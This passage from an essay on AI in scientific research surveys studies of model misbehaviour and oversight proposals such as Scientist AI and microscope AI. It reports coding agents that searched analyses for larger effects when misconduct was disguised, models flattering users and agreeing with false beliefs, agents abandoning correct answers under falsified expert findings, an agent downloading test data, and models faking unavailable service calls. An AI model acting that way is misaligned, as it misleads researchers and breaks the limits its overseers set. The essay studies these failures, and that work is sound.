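| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, enough data | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When asked for harsh criticism, the model dismissed a real effect. In the last row, it mostly refused to report a positive result, so the 100% does not simply reflect flattery. The model instead claimed too confidently that there was no effect, when there were too few data to tell. A researcher who wants criticism could ask for it separately, after a neutral report.

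Balani and Panda also describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them misconduct. When the same request was disguised as a way to report uncertainty, the agents searched through different analyses for larger effects. They had apparently learned to recognise a request for misconduct but not to notice when they were committing it themselves.

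Models also agree with people too readily. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test of seven model families in which a plain statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average. Participants in another study trusted flattering models more and rated them as less biased, so users may not complain.

AI agents may be more likely to give up a correct answer when an expert contradicts it. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), agents correctly answered a question about a medical image and then received a false finding. They abandoned their answers far more often when the finding was presented as a quotation from a radiologist than when it came from a software tool. The format also differed, so the radiologist's authority is only one possible explanation.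 An AI that defers like this is least useful when the expert is mistaken. *The second half of harness design* (2026) therefore recommends that research groups of people and AI systems keep their disagreements on record and settle them with new evidence, instead of following the expert or the majority.

Evidence on whether models stay within their permissions is mixed. None of the models that Yang and colleagues tested looked at test data when they should not have, but DiscoveryAgent downloaded some test data during a long project with internet access. Models also broke other limits. When a task required calling an outside service that was unavailable, six of the seven models simulated the call.

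The models therefore follow the published rules well in familiar cases and less well when following them means stopping without a result. Newer models may do better, but a laboratory needs tests of the model it uses, because the developer's rules describe only how the model should behave. Where possible, the laboratory should also enforce limits in the computer system, as Queen and colleagues did when they blocked the web addresses.

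### The case for less autonomy

If oversight is this difficult, scientists could use AI that needs less of it. In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) argues that it doesn't. Supporters say that autonomous systems will improve health, cut costs and speed up work on problems such as climate change. Hosseini replies that autonomous research helps people only if it serves their values, which are hard to translate into instructions. Claims of savings often leave out the cost of supervising the systems and correcting their mistakes. On climate change, Hosseini thinks people already know enough to act. Hosseini wants "AI in the loop" instead of humans in the loop, so that people do the science and AI checks and strengthens it.

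The point about costs is convincing, because few comparisons of people and AI include the time spent on supervision. The point about climate change doesn't apply to many other fields. For most diseases, for example, nobody has a plan for a cure that is ready to carry out.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a technical alternative in 2025, called Scientist AI. It would explain the world and answer questions, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part of the system would generate theories that fit the data and estimate how probable each is. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

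P(answer) = Σ P(theory) × P(answer if the theory is true).

For example, the students asked whether diagnostic tests wear out batteries. The system might give a probability of 60% to the theory that they do, and 40% to the theory that the laboratory tested ageing batteries more often. A randomised experiment would show faster wear with a probability of 90% under the first theory and 10% under the second. The system would therefore put the overall probability of seeing faster wear at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would put it at 90%. People would then decide whether to run the experiment.

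Bengio and colleagues also suggest using such a system as a guard for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. People would still have to define harm and set the limit. Somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out the answer, so its safety depends partly on how people use it.

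Evan Hubinger described microscope AI in 2019 and credited the idea to Chris Olah, who studies the inside of neural networks. People would train a model to make predictions, examine it to find out what it had learned, and then use that knowledge to make decisions without the model. The knot project was similar, since the mathematicians' theorem does not depend on the network.

This gives people a lot of control, but it only works for knowledge they can extract and understand. The grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas but would still lose to it. For a relationship with thousands of small parts, such as the one between DNA and height, people may have to use the model's predictions directly.

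### What restraint could cost

Critics reply that human review delays useful results. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, describes a study in which thousands of agents each analysed part of a large dataset on how altering genes affects cells across the brain. The agents finished in minutes work that the researchers estimate would have taken people months. If such work leads to a treatment, every delay leaves patients untreated for longer.

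When AI cuts a task from months to minutes, people have plenty of time to review the results. Even if the review takes a week, the project is still months ahead. Review becomes the main delay when agents produce thousands of findings that each need attention, or when people must approve many small steps. Laboratory work often takes longer than reviewing findings or approving steps, and a good review saves time by keeping weak candidates out of the lab.

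Another objection is that competition may lead people to abandon restraint. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that act will outcompete those that only advise people. A system that acts doesn't have to wait for a person, and it can learn faster by choosing which data to collect. A laboratory that insists on human decisions might publish later than its rivals, and a company or country might give up its limits for fear of falling behind.

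This argument shows that restraint is hard for a group to keep up alone, not that autonomy is safe. Shared rules would reduce the pressure. If every journal required complete records of AI research, for example, no group would gain by leaving them out. Oversight can also be an advantage if it prevents failures, as it seems to have done in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. A group gains little by publishing first if it then has to retract its papers. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, and the advantage may shrink as models improve.

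### Research that could be dangerous

Restraint is most justified where a mistake or deliberate misuse could hurt people outside the laboratory, as in some work on pathogens and toxic chemicals. Luo and colleagues mention a framework by Tang and colleagues that combines human oversight, agent alignment and feedback from the environment. People would decide who may use a system and for what. Developers would train the AI to recognise and refuse dangerous tasks. The AI would also learn the likely effects of its actions, for instance in a simulated laboratory, before being allowed to use a real one.

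Several independent barriers are safer than a model's refusal alone. Hosseini cites a Financial Times investigation which found that people could use freely available software to get past developers' protections in less than ten minutes. Suppliers can also check orders for dangerous materials, and laboratories can require a second person's approval before equipment runs certain procedures. These checks still work if the AI has failed or someone has tampered with it.

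Restrictions can also hinder legitimate research. A political scientist told Ai2 that limits on what AI systems may discuss could obstruct studies of political violence and human rights abuses. Developers can reduce this problem by giving verified researchers wider access, but whoever decides which researchers qualify needs to know the field well enough to tell a strange but useful project from a dangerous one.
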